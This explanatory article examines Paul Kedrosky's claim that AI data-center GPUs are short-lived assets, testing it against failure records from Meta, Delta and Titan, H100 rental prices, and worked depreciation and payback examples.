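# Paul Kedrosky on GPU depreciation and the short economic life of AI data-center assets

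## Kedrosky's argument that AI data centers are short-lived assets

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and a few other companies, known as hyperscalers, run the world's largest data centers. In *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (March 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson put the biggest investors' spending on artificial intelligence at about $700 billion a year. The largest expense in a new AI data center is its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing and come mostly from Nvidia. Investors, executives and analysts disagree about how long these chips stay useful. Paul Kedrosky thinks they last only a few years, and that this makes the AI build-out different from the railroad and fiber-optic booms people often compare it to.

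Kedrosky is a partner at the venture capital firm SK Ventures and a research fellow at MIT, and he writes a newsletter that goes mainly to hedge funds and other professional investors. He came to the subject through economic statistics. In *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst* (Thompson, 2025), he says he calculated that data-center spending probably accounted for about half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, then redid the calculation four or five ways to try to prove himself wrong. He calls AI an incredibly important technology and treats the overbuilding as a separate issue.

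### Three meanings of a chip's "life"

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it expects to use for more than a year. The company deducts part of the price from its profit each year over the time it expects to use the assets, which accountants call depreciation.

Much of the disagreement over GPUs comes from confusing different meanings of "life." A chip's accounting life, which company filings call its "useful life," is the number of years over which a company depreciates it. Its physical life is how long it works before it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run.

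Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and its owner depreciates it over six years, at $5,000 a year. The chip could physically run until year eight, but its economic life ends after year four, when customers will no longer pay enough for its work to cover its electricity and cooling. At that point its book value is still $10,000, even though running it would lose money.

A chip that still works perfectly can lose its economic value because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. According to *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, once the power and cooling for an older chip cost more than its output sells for, the chip's value falls toward zero, whatever its depreciation schedule.

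Estimates of how long AI chips last vary. Tim DeStefano, a researcher at Georgetown's business school, told CNN's Clare Duffy (2025), in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, that the chips probably break down after five to ten years but have an economic life of three to five. Thompson (2025), in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, wrote that the large technology companies typically spread the chips' cost over five years, while most analysts expected them to replace their most advanced chips every two or three. The blog post *Depreciation* (2025) describes an earlier mismatch among Bitcoin miners, who made their profits look higher by depreciating their specialized machines over five years when one estimate of the economic life was 16 months.

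### From "not railroads" to "a warehouse full of bananas"

Kedrosky's July 2025 essay, "Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy", is mostly about the size of AI spending. He estimated that capital spending on AI data centers, as a share of GDP, had reached around 20% of the railroad peak and was still rising quickly. He also cited an estimate of about 2% of US GDP for 2025. Fortune (2025) credited that estimate to Kedrosky, but he attributes it in the essay to an unnamed analyst who calculated it from Nvidia's data-center sales.

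"These are not railroads," Kedrosky wrote of AI data centers, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. He said nobody was building "century-long infrastructure" and described the data centers as short-lived facilities on "declining-cost technology curves" that need "frequent hardware replacement to preserve margins". Computing gets cheaper every year, so a rival with newer chips can charge less for the same work. The owner of older chips must then buy new ones or accept a thinner margin, so the chips' economic life can end while they still work.

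An August sequel, "Honey, AI Capex Keeps Eating… Everything", returned to the size of AI spending. The blog post *Paul Kedrosky* (2025) reproduces its opening, which compares AI spending to a golden retriever alone in a room full of food bowls.

In the September interview with Thompson, Kedrosky said that GPUs make up roughly 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center for companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon. He said most of the rest goes to cooling and energy, with a relatively small share for the frame, the concrete pad and the land. Thompson later recalled the argument as a comparison between bananas and steel: a train can run on a steel rail for decades, but a banana goes brown and the owner has to buy another.

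Kedrosky gave the fullest version of this argument in December 2025, in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, an interview published by the economist Paul Krugman (2025). He said that equipment accounts for 65 to 70% of a data center's cost, and that a data center full of GPUs is "like a warehouse full of bananas". He said perishability is what separates the AI boom from railroads, canals and rural electrification.

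His reason had changed since July, though. He told Krugman that better chips are not the main cause of turnover in the largest data centers. Chips there fail early, he said, because training (the long, heavy computation that produces an AI model) runs them hot around the clock. Kedrosky reasonably presents early failure and obsolescence as a "double whammy", but they need separate evidence. His July argument about obsolescence could hold even if chips are as durable as their owners say.

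He is also imprecise about the shares of cost. The 65 to 70% in the Krugman interview is for equipment as a whole. Later in that interview he puts "the chips themselves" at 60 to 70%, higher than the 50 to 60% he gave Thompson in September. A reasonable reading is that GPUs alone are somewhat over half the cost and all the computing equipment is about two thirds. The difference matters little if the servers and networking gear around the chips age about as fast as the chips.

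Krugman then compared the AI boom to the telecom boom of the 1990s, which bankrupted many companies but left fiber in the ground that eventually became useful. He asked whether the AI boom would leave only burned-out chips, and Kedrosky agreed, calling them "a bunch of burnt out cases". Krugman offered shale wells as a closer parallel, since their output falls much faster than a conventional well's and many investors lost money by assuming otherwise. Kedrosky took up that comparison too.

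### The powered shell

Kedrosky also reports the industry's reply, which is that builders have created a powered shell, a building with electricity and cooling that is ready for whatever computing equipment comes next. On this view, the owner replaces the chips when they wear out or become outdated.

Kedrosky replies that even if a new owner got the data center's power, cooling, walls and concrete for free, they would still have to pay most of the original cost, because most of it was for chips.

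A data center's yearly depreciation depends heavily on how long its chips last. Suppose that of every $100 spent, $65 buys chips and $35 buys a shell that lasts 20 years. If the chips last three years, dividing each part's price by its life gives a yearly depreciation of $65 ÷ 3 plus $35 ÷ 20, or about $23.40. The table compares this with chips that last six years and railroad track that lasts forty. All the lifespans are illustrative. The last column shows how much of the $100 would remain if a bust came after three years and each part had lost value evenly.

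| What $100 buys | Wear per year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, chips last 3 years | $23.40 | about $30 |
| Data center, chips last 6 years | $12.60 | about $62 |
| Railroad track, lasts 40 years | $2.50 | $92.50 |

The yearly cost depends mostly on how long the chips last. Doubling their life from three years to six nearly halves it, while doubling the shell's life from 20 years to 40 lowers it by less than a dollar. The exact share of chips also matters little. At $55 of chips and $45 of shell, the three-year case still comes to about $20.60. Kedrosky's contrast with track holds in both cases, since even six-year chips wear out five times as fast, but whether a failed boom leaves anything worth salvaging depends heavily on how long the chips last. Six years is plausible. Sean Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had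 never retired a server with A100s, Nvidia chips that date from 2020.

One weak spot in Kedrosky's answer to the powered-shell reply is that he treats a refill as a repeat of the original purchase. The falling cost of computing that makes old chips obsolete also makes their replacements cheaper for a given amount of work. An owner who wants only to maintain the old level of output would not have to spend another $65. An owner who wants to keep up with rivals might have to, and this is presumably what Kedrosky means by replacement "to preserve margins". The size of the second bill therefore depends partly on competition, which could be much weaker after a bust than during the boom.

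The other concerns the building shell, which Kedrosky gives up so readily. In the same interview, he describes a scramble for electricity. Speculators buy land with rights to power in the hope that a data-center builder will want it, and Amazon has complained to Oregon's utility regulator that it cannot get the power it expected for three data centers there. While grid connections are this scarce, a building that already has one is worth more than its concrete and cooling pipes. A slump in demand would ease the shortage and reduce that premium just when the owner wanted to sell.

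Kedrosky's sharpest warning is to local governments. He says regional development officials justify very large subsidies and tax abatements by calling data centers "the factories of the new industrial revolution". He objects that data centers won't last as long as these officials hope, and he calls the idea of a "perpetually useful" fixed asset really dangerous. In the example above, only $35 of the $100 goes to a lasting local asset. A subsidy can still be worthwhile, since factories replace their machines too, and a tenant that keeps refilling the building renews the equipment that a county might tax. But the county then depends on the tenant spending most of the original sum again every few years, and a tax break agreed at the start does not oblige the tenant to do so.

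### How well track and fiber held up

Kedrosky's benchmarks deserve some of the same scrutiny. Railroad track could last for decades, but much of it proved to have little value because it was on lines that nobody wanted to use. Kedrosky himself said in the March 2026 conversation with Thompson that owners eventually abandoned roughly half of the track miles built in the peak periods of the mid-nineteenth century.

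Writing off half the track at once leaves about $46 of the railroad's $100 after three years, more than for the data center with three-year chips but less than for the one with six-year chips. This overstates the railroads' loss, because the lines were abandoned gradually and had carried some traffic first. A glut of data centers would also require a write-off, though owners could at least move the chips elsewhere.

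Only part of a nineteenth-century railroad was "century-long infrastructure". The graded roadbed, the bridges and the right of way lasted, but untreated wooden ties rotted within several years, and the early rails on busy lines could wear out within about a decade. Railroad companies had to keep paying to replace them to keep trains running. A 40-year life is a fair figure for modern track but a generous one for track from the boom Kedrosky has in mind.

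Fiber is the better case for him, and it has a similar structure. The cables that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s are the foundation of today's internet, as Duffy points out, so they have already been in use for more than 25 years. But fiber needs lasers, amplifiers and switches to carry data, and operators have replaced these with faster generations while leaving the cable in place. Money from the telecom boom went into both kinds of asset, though people remember the fiber because it survived. In a passage that Thompson quotes, the analyst Azeem Azhar describes how the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions to new network operators, who spent the money on switching gear as well as cable.

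A fiber network also has a durable shell and short-lived electronics, so Kedrosky's argument depends on how the cost is divided between them. Digging trenches and securing rights of way make up much of the cost of a buried cable, and whoever bought one cheaply after the crash could put it into service by adding equipment at the ends. Whoever buys a bankrupt data center with dead chips gets only the shell, which is the cheaper part, and must still pay for new chips, which are the more expensive part. In Duffy's report, Kedrosky claims that data centers will not keep the same potential for use over time without continuing investment in new chips, which roughly fits this difference.

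"Burnt out cases" goes further than that, and it is in some tension with what Kedrosky said three months later. In December he had said AI differed from fiber because its assets would have no second use. In March 2026, explaining to Thompson why AI is a bubble, he described a regular sequence in which investors overbuild, the assets cannot pay off the debt behind them, a reset follows, and people "maybe" find another use for what is left. He listed fiber, rural electricity, railroads and canals as precedents and said it would be a first in modern economic history if AI did not follow the same sequence.

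The two statements are consistent if they refer to different assets. Kedrosky also told Thompson that demand from data centers is accidentally building out parts of the electrical grid, in which the United States had underinvested for years. Transmission lines and transformers can serve other customers. He was less hopeful about the natural gas plants that hyperscalers build to supply their own sites, which he said also have long lives and so risk being stranded.

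## Whether training wears chips out before they become obsolete

Most critics of how technology companies account for their chips argue that better chips will soon make today's chips outdated. Kedrosky says the heat of nonstop training usually breaks chips before that happens. If he is right, even an owner who is happy with old technology has to keep buying hardware.

### The race car and the church car

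Kedrosky divides the work of a data center into training and inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. He told Krugman that a training job keeps at least 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs running at full capacity around the clock, while inference is busier during the day than at night. To show that hours of use are a poor measure of wear, he compares two used cars that were each driven for about 50 hours in a year. A buyer would prefer the one driven to church every Sunday to the one that ran two 24-hour races.

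He said that chips fail at a high rate in their first two to three years, though some last much longer. He put the mean time between failures (the total operating hours of a group of chips divided by the number of failures) at about two and a half years. In a data center with 10,000 or 20,000 GPUs, he said, a chip should fail every three or four hours. He gave no source for either figure.

Kedrosky guessed that training makes up about 60% of data-center work. He expects the amount of training to decline as its returns diminish, and if it does, the wear on chips should ease.

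### Two figures that do not match

The two figures measure the same thing, so one can be checked against the other. The average interval between failures in a data center equals a single chip's mean time between failures divided by the number of chips. Two and a half years is 21,900 hours.

| GPUs in the data center | Interval if the mean is 2.5 years | Mean if a chip fails every 3 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
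| 10,000 | 2.2 hours | 3.4 to 4.6 years |
| 20,000 | 1.1 hours | 6.8 to 9.1 years |

The figures differ by less than a factor of two for the smaller data center, which is acceptable in conversation, but by a factor of about three or four for the larger one, which changes the argument. If every failure permanently disables a chip and failures occur at a constant rate, the share of chips still working after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the mean time between failures in years. Only about 30% of the original chips would survive three years with a mean of 2.5 years, compared with 64 to 72% with a mean of 6.8 to 9.1 years.

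Kedrosky's figure of three or four hours may well come from Meta, whose best-known training run falls within the range of sizes he gives and was interrupted about every three hours.

### What failed in Meta's training run

Meta's engineers described that run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They trained their largest model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and over 54 days they recorded 419 unplanned interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72. The rest included 54 software bugs, 35 problems with network switches and cables, and 32 cases of unplanned maintenance. (The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.)

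The run used about 21.2 million GPU-hours, so Meta had one interruption from any cause for every 50,000 GPU-hours, or 5.8 years of one chip's time. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 of the interruptions, or one for about every 96,500 GPU-hours (11 years). At that rate, about 9% of the GPUs would cause an interruption each year. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same 9% and extends it to about 27% over three years.

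*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the 50,000-hour figure as the failure rate of a single H100. This overstates how often the chip fails, because the 419 interruptions behind the figure include bugs and bad cables.

Even the 9% counts faults that interrupted training, not GPUs that permanently failed. Thousands of GPUs work in lockstep during training, so one fault anywhere can stop the whole job until software restarts it from a saved copy. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days. Their paper does not give the number of GPUs they scrapped.

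A large number of GPU errors doesn't mean that many chips have died. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors over 855 days on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. More than 38,000 were memory errors of one type, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. Another 2,136 came from a small control processor on the GPU, and operators could clear them with a reset or a reboot. The most serious memory faults, in which two bits go wrong at once, occurred on only six GPUs (0.7%), mostly during testing, and operators probably replaced those GPUs. The 0.7% excludes chips that failed for other reasons, and Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time, so it isn't a reliable estimate for a training cluster.

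The Meta figures also cannot show that the chips are durable, because a failure rate measured over 54 days is weak evidence of how chips age. About one in a thousand thirty-year-olds in a rich country dies each year, which gives a "mean time between deaths" of a thousand years, but people die much sooner because the death rate rises with age. Engineers expect hardware to fail often at first, as defects come to light, then at a low and steady rate, and then more often as parts wear out. Epoch AI chose Meta's data because it thought the H100s were in the steady middle period. The wear Kedrosky describes would appear as a failure rate that rises with age, which a single average cannot show.

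Kedrosky's own description is ambiguous, because manufacturing defects would also produce many early failures followed by a long tail of survivors. In a June 2024 post quoted by sysdesign-wiki, Meta reported one such pattern, in which GPUs disappear from their server's internal connections more often early in life and the problem "settles as the server ages."

### Newer records from large fleets

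Meta has since published a second set of failure data, from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computing, previously the top cause of interruptions, accounted for only 7.4%, while GPU memory became the top cause at 22.9%. Together, these faults occurred at a rate of about 3% of GPUs per year, compared with 9% in the earlier run. Adding all faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, a category that includes some GPU faults and many bad storage drives, raises the rate to about 5%.

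So Meta lowered its rate of GPU interruptions while doing the kind of work that Kedrosky says ruins chips. But Salpekar and colleagues credit this partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", and a GPU that engineers remove from a job early can no longer interrupt it. If Meta threw those GPUs away, its spending on replacements could have stayed flat or risen while interruptions fell.

The same paper has the figure most favorable to Kedrosky. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. That is 3.4 years per GPU, not far from his two and a half. The figure again covers failures of every kind, in a cluster spread over several buildings. Failures in a large fleet can also sound alarming even when the chips are reliable. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, by two Nvidia engineers (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), calls a 0.01% failure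 rate "a daily guarantee" at 10,000 GPUs. If they mean 0.01% a day, the average chip would go 27 years between failures.

In a later version of the Delta study, which covers 11.7 million GPU-hours, Cui and colleagues found that the newer H100s had memory errors 3.2 times as often per GPU as A100s, although the rest of the H100's hardware was more reliable. Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and its A100s have 40, so the error rate per gigabyte was only about 1.3 times as high. This comparison is between two products and does not directly measure the effect of training.

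*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Papka, Gropp and colleagues, 2025) is an even larger study, covering 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers. Its 67.77 million GPU-hours average less than nine months per chip.

Modal, a company that rents GPUs from the big cloud providers and runs its customers' programs on them, sees a wider mix of work. Belotti and Chang (2025) write in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* that people underestimate how unreliable GPUs are. When one goes bad, Modal takes the whole server out of use and either reinstalls its software or gets rid of it. Most of the rented servers it gets rid of go back to a cloud provider, often after less than a day of use, so Modal cannot know how old a chip was or whether it ever worked again.

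### Heat, power swings and slow chips

Kedrosky also told Krugman that heat damage can be "insidious", because chips may slow down without breaking. Meta's engineers built tools to find slow GPUs during Llama 3's training, since one can hold up thousands of others. Belotti and Chang found that one provider ran its H100s too hot for a few months in 2025, sometimes at over 90°C. The chips began to slow at around 75°C, and at 94°C they ran at only about half their peak speed.

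However, a hot chip automatically slows down to prevent damage, and it recovers when it cools. Meta saw this every day, when midday heat changed its training speed by 1 to 2%. A slow chip may therefore have bad cooling rather than lasting damage, and fixing the cooling is much cheaper than buying a new GPU.

Power spikes are a plausible way for training to do permanent harm. According to Uptime Institute's *AI power fluctuations strain both budgets and hardware* (2025), training makes a GPU's power use spike for a few milliseconds at a time, sometimes past its rated limit, and over time the resulting heat stress can degrade the chip and the parts that feed it power. Kedrosky instead blames running chips flat out. Amber Villegas-Williamson, a consultant at the institute, has her own car analogy, in which over-revving wears out an engine faster than a constant speed does. If the institute is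 right, a training job that ran perfectly steadily might be fairly gentle on the chips.

Villegas-Williamson was speaking to Bloomberg's Naureen Malik, who interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026). Almost all of them said the strain was evident. Some operators had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. Turbines cracked, and cranks broke off gas engines. Malik reports that swings in power demand are particularly hard on the power supply during training, when all the GPUs speed up and slow down in unison.

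But nearly all of this damage is to the power and cooling equipment, which Kedrosky accepts as durable. Cracked or worn parts could also damage the chips indirectly, by causing electrical arcs. If the problem persists, the 20-year life assumed for the building and its equipment in the earlier example is too long, which would strengthen his case against the powered shell for a reason he did not give.

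*Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, a study of the Summit supercomputer's 27,648 V100 GPUs, tested the effect of heat more directly. It linked serious memory errors to periods of high power use but found no significant link to higher temperatures. The type of work could also matter, since Delta's staff noticed that errors in the control processor tended to coincide with demanding machine-learning tests. These findings come closest to Kedrosky's distinction, but none of the studies compares chips used for training with similar chips used for inference, so his analogy of the race car and the church car remains a reasonable guess about engineering.

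### Chips past their third year

The popular claim that data-center GPUs last one to three years often appears alongside Kedrosky's argument, but it isn't his. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an unnamed Google architect. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's Twitter post. He suspects it came from a paid interview, where experts have a reason to sound certain.

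The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220, or 22%, had either a serious memory error or a lost connection to the server. On Titan, both were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU's circuit board and often led to a replacement.

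Titan's GPUs did wear with age. Lost connections and the first of two waves of memory errors both peaked at around three and a half years. *Analyzing a five-year failure record of a leadership-class supercomputer*, which probably concerns the same machine, found that the system was at least twice as reliable at the start as it was later. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* tied the GPUs' reliability to how well heat could escape. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and the GPUs at the top failed sooner.

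This evidence supports Kedrosky's general idea that hot chips age faster, but at a much slower pace than he suggests. Goedecke points out that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest third of each cabinet survived three years. More than 90% of the best-placed of them survived six years, as did more than 60% of the worst-placed. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years and a constant failure rate, about 9% would survive six years.

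Titan is an imperfect stand-in for an AI data center. Its GPUs ran scientific programs, and each could draw only about a third as much power as an H100, which can draw about 700 watts. The resistor flaw may have been specific to that product. The GPUs that Oak Ridge installed from 2016 on had few failures, though they were also in use for less time.

Researchers still use Titan's data because few other datasets track GPUs for as long. *SSH-Net* (2026), a method for predicting when GPUs will fail, uses it seven years after the machine shut down. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, so the oldest are now about four years old. Their owners must know how many have failed, but Meta's published failure counts do not separate failures by the age of the chip.

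## Whether older chips keep earning money

A four-year-old H100 that still works is worth keeping only if customers will pay enough to use it. Kedrosky's critics say customers keep paying for much longer than three years. By late 2026 rental prices supported their view, though that year was unusually good for owners of old chips.

### The case for a long working life

The usual argument that older chips keep earning money is that they move to less demanding work as they age. theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* calls this a "value cascade". A GPU spends its first two years training new models, which takes the fastest hardware. In years three and four it runs finished models for customers who want quick answers, and in years five and six it does batch work that isn't urgent. On this view, new chips displace older ones from the most valuable work, but the older ones still bring in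 revenue. Even so, theCUBE Research thinks Nvidia's faster release schedule will push the big cloud companies toward depreciating GPUs over about five years instead of six.

The cascade describes what owners could do with old chips, but it doesn't include prices for the later stages. Retirement dates are more concrete. According to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*, Microsoft's Azure cloud service retired its K80, P100 and P40 servers in 2023, seven to nine years after Nvidia launched those chips, and its V100 servers in 2025, after about seven and a half years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, adds that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, and that failure was not why either company retired these chips.

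These figures somewhat overstate the chips' working lives, because they count from Nvidia's launch date. Cloud companies keep buying a model after its launch, so a V100 that Azure bought in 2019 and retired in 2025 would have worked for six years. A chip can also stay on a cloud company's price list when few customers rent it.

The investor Gavin Baker had more direct evidence of demand. In March 2026, Thompson relayed Baker's report that H100s had become more expensive over the previous two months because of demand from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Baker also said that some companies, including Amazon, were still running six-year-old A100s at full capacity, and that rental prices for those chips had barely changed. Thompson had been persuaded by the banana comparison six months earlier, but he now told Kedrosky that the chips sounded "a little more like steel".

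In August, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, found a customer willing to commit to old chips for years. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes A100 contracts that run into 2029. A contract like this is better evidence than one day's rent because the customer has agreed to keep paying when much newer chips will be on sale, though how much better depends on the price.

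Software could also extend a chip's working life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument at the DealBook Summit on November 18. Baker has argued that more efficient models make older chips more valuable, a view that appears in the Hungarian news item *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). If a model needs half as much computing per answer, an old chip can produce twice as many answers an hour. But new chips can also double their output, and the price of an answer may then fall, so the old chip's owner gains only if people ask for a lot more answers.

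Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers a reason to think they will. It finds that the cheapest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complete a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that demand for these models keeps older GPUs useful. (Ornn runs a market for computing power and sells products tied to GPU prices.)

### What an hour on an H100 costs

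No single rental-price series covers the H100's whole history. Princeton CITP's note gives an early peak and a figure for December 2025 from Silicon Data, which publishes daily rental benchmarks. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) uses prices from Ornn for the following summer. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds with a sample of 36 advertised rates.

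| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | over $8 | not specified | Princeton CITP |
| December 17, 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data | Princeton CITP |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn | 정 |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | transactions | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | median advertised rate | EconoTimes |

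The two October figures differ by 79 cents in the same week, so small movements between rows mean little. Overall, rents fell by about three quarters from the peak to the end of 2025, then recovered part of the loss. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, reports that H100 rents rose nearly 60% in the year to November 2026. Starting from Silicon Data's $2.10, that would bring the rent to a little over $3.30.

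The November reports that older chips had held their price also came from Silicon Data. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, told Yahoo Finance that older GPUs were keeping their value better than expected and that rents for certain older chips had risen (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). The company's benchmarks track on-demand rents, paid without a long commitment. An owner who signed a three-year contract at 2025 prices would not have collected the increase.

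Data on resale prices is much scarcer. HardverFokusz.hu cites an October report from Silicon Data that A100s and H100s had kept more of their value than expected, while the newer B200s were reselling for 158% of their original price. Buyers probably pay that premium to avoid waiting for a new chip.

### How an owner gets the money back

Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 installed. Its owner rents it out for 80% of the hours in a year, at $2.50 an hour, and spends $4,380 a year running it. The first year's rent comes to $17,520, which leaves $13,140 after running costs. The table shows the owner's running total for three paths the rent could take.

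| End of year | Rent falls 25% a year | Rent holds for a second year, then falls 25% a year | Rent never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,140 | $13,140 | $13,140 |
| 2 | $21,900 | $26,280 | $26,280 |
| 3 | $27,375 | $35,040 | $39,420 |
| 4 | $30,386 | $40,515 | $52,560 |
| 5 | $31,550 | $43,526 | $65,700 |

If the rent falls 25% a year from the start, the chip is worth running for only five years, because in year six the rent no longer covers the running costs. By then it has earned back only about $31,500 of the $40,000. If the rent never falls, the chip pays for itself in just over three years. So a chip can have a long economic life and still be a bad purchase, even before counting interest on the money used to buy it.

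In the middle column, one extra year at full rent turns a loss of more than $8,000 into a small profit. Chips earn most of their money early, so even a brief shortage can save someone who already owns them from a loss.

A fall of 25% a year is slower than the H100's past decline. Its price dropped from over $8 to $2.10 in about three years at most, or by at least a third a year.

### Two pessimistic accounts, checked against 2026 prices

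In a note for Princeton CITP, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar replies to Nvidia, whose spokesperson had cited the secondary market as evidence that old chips keep their value. Kshirsagar thinks there are too few buyers for the number of chips Nvidia sells, since most companies rent their computing instead of running their own data centers. He also expects each new generation to lower the price of the last. He notes that used Teslas lost 25 to 30% of their value a year when Tesla cut the price of its new cars. He took chip rental prices in December 2025 as confirmation, and wrote that owners were earning little more than their operating costs.

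That was too pessimistic even at the time. If the rest of the server and the cooling double the H100's 700 watts, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about 14 cents an hour. Staff, space and repairs add to that, but running costs in the example above are only about 63 cents per rented hour. After those costs, the owner would keep most of the H100's $2.10 and about half of the $1.35 that Silicon Data gave for an A100.

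Kshirsagar also predicted that H100s in data centers short of power would become uneconomical "at any rental price" once Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, arrived in quantity. He cited a Silicon Data figure that Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient. But by 정's figures, an H100 rented for almost half as much as a B200 in September 2026. Customers who could choose either chip would be unlikely to pay that much for an H100 if the B200 were close to 25 times better for their work.

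His point about electricity is harder to dismiss. If a site has a fixed supply of power, every old chip takes up power that a new one could use to earn more. The cost of keeping an H100 is then the income the owner gives up by not replacing it, which could be far more than 14 cents an hour. But this applies only if the owner can get new chips and has somewhere to put them. Rajgopal points out that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. Tom's Hardware lists power constraints among the reasons that old GPUs stay profitable. Kedrosky and Tom's Hardware can both be right, because a power shortage favors replacing old chips only in buildings that could take new ones. Elsewhere, it helps old chips stay in use.

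Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. By his figures, reported by Tully (2026) in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth. He thinks this happens because better chips overtake older ones, not because the older ones wear out.

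Part of his disagreement with the optimists is over how to define a chip's life. Brightman considers it over when the chip's revenue no longer covers running costs, a yearly share of the purchase price and the cost of capital. An owner deciding whether to switch off an old chip can ignore the purchase price, because that money is already spent. In the example above, with rent falling 25% a year and the purchase price spread over six years, the chip makes an accounting loss from year three but is still worth running through year five.

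The loss in year four also looks wrong for chips that reached that age in 2026. At October's transaction price of $2.74, the owner in the example would have about $14,800 left after running costs. Subtracting a sixth of the purchase price and a 10% charge for capital still leaves a profit of about $4,200. Brightman's second-year figure is more useful because it shows how much an owner's return depends on when they bought the chip. An owner who made $36,000 in one year had nearly recovered a $40,000 outlay before rents collapsed, while someone who bought the same chip in 2025 did not have those earlier earnings.

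### Kedrosky's reply

When Thompson put Baker's evidence to him, Kedrosky began with his comparison of the race car and the church car. He said chips used mainly for inference last longer, so giving one lifespan for all GPUs is misleading. That might explain why some old chips survive, but it doesn't explain why their rental prices rose. If training does ruin chips, the value cascade fails at its first step, since the chips it sends to inference have already spent two years in training. The failure records give little sign that training ruins chips. Zeoli calculates that the Delta supercomputer replaced fewer than 1% of its A100s and H100s a year, although Delta was not a dedicated training cluster.

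Kedrosky also said that Nvidia limits the supply of new chips to protect its 73% gross margin, which creates "a kind of artificial scarcity". Meanwhile, start-ups are designing chips that run trained models with less electricity and cooling. He named Taalas, a Toronto company whose chips he said produce tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, about 75 times as fast. He expects such companies to make Nvidia's chips obsolete by undercutting them on price, and he called the strength of the H100 "a transient phenomenon".

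In December 2025 Kedrosky had put early wear first among the reasons for chips' short lives. By March he was again relying mostly on obsolescence, as he had in his July essay. He also said that the recent prices had nothing to do with whether an H100 would last fifteen years or two. Few people claim that chips last fifteen years. Tully notes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives five to six years for the company's chips and servers. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in October that a GPU lasts at least eight years.

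Nvidia deliberately holding back chips is probably not the main cause of the shortage, given how fast its sales are growing. Duprey reports that its data-center revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter it announced in August 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. Higher prices could account for some of that, but a company that was holding back chips would have trouble more than doubling its sales. When Nvidia announced those results, Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said that supply would remain a constraint at least through the end of its fiscal 2028, in January 2028. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but if she is right, "transient" means nearly two years from when Kedrosky used the word, long enough to determine whether many of today's chips pay for themselves.

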